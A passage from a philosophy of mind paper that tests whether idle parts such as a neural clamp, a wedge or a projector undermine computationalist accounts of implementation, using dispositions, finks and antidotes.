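 network with idle clamp      the five neurons      responds correctly
 projected array with         the projected array   often goes wrong
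  input checker
```

These seem to be the right results for someone who accepts the restriction. Theories of causation sometimes treat the backup assassin similarly. If we hold fixed that the backup doesn't shoot, the dictator's death depends on the other assassin's shot. The remedy also covers simpler devices than the clamp. Suppose someone puts a wedge beside the switch in the blinker's middle cell, so that the switch can't move to "off". The switch never moves that way during the run, so it never touches the wedge. If we remove the wedge for the test, the cell responds as it should.

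Klein's theory leads to a similar result for different reasons. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes two ways of preventing a disposition from showing itself. A "fink" destroys the relevant internal structure when something triggers the disposition. An "antidote", in Alexander Bird's sense, interferes with the events between the trigger and the result. Someone who swallows poison and then an antidote may survive, but the poison was still poisonous. The clamp is an antidote, because it would override a neuron's response to red light without altering the neuron. The network therefore still has its disposition to distinguish red from green, even though the clamp would prevent it from doing so. An idle clamp also doesn't affect how the neurons' intrinsic properties change, and on Klein's theory the computing depends only on those changes.

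This separates a network's disposition to respond correctly from whether it would in fact do so. Mallah and Chalmers combined the two when they required an implementation to behave correctly in states it never enters. A network can have the disposition even if its surroundings make it certain not to respond correctly. A computationalist who relies on dispositions has to give up the simple idea that a system's computation is determined by what the system would do.

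The clamp is an antidote only if it is outside the system whose dispositions are in question. If a manufacturer sets steel rods into a vase so that it can't break, the vase isn't fragile, and nobody would say that the rods were interfering with its fragility. Similarly, if every neuron had contained its own clamp from the beginning, it would be odd to say that the network was disposed to distinguish colours. Kanai and Ma require a system to include everything in the organisation that it is supposed to realise. This prevents someone from leaving out necessary parts, but it doesn't determine whether to leave out an extra part such as the clamp.

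Removing idle parts as a remedy also depends on how we identify them, so the choice between the tests of use and removal matters again. Throughout the run, the clamp measures every neuron's voltage, compares it with the recording, and sends a current of zero. By the test of use, the y register is active even if it only ever contains 0, because the device reads it and writes to it. The clamp seems to be active for the same reason. If so, it is part of the system and we can't remove it before testing. The network then fails to realise its organisation whenever the clamp is on, and a computationalist who relies on that organisation faces the original paradox again.

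The removal test correctly classifies the clamp as idle, but it also classifies the corner cells and the constant register as idle, and a defender of full counterfactual sensitivity wants to keep those. Applied to the 162 entries, the test removes all but the 13 that the blinker uses. The resulting grid still differs from a film, because its lit cells help to produce the next pattern. But that difference depends almost entirely on what the grid's parts do on the actual run, rather than on what they would have done otherwise.

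Removing parts doesn't always give a definite answer, either. In Muhlestein's projected array, we could remove either the lamps or the projector without changing a reading, but not both. If we remove the projector first, the lamps become necessary, and we are left with the free-running array, on which computationalists expect Woody to smell the rose. If we remove the lamps first, the projector becomes necessary, and every reading comes from the film. To get the verdict they want, computationalists would need a reason to start with the projector. They could say that it isn't part of Woody, but they would have to show this without relying on the counterfactuals that the test was supposed to identify.
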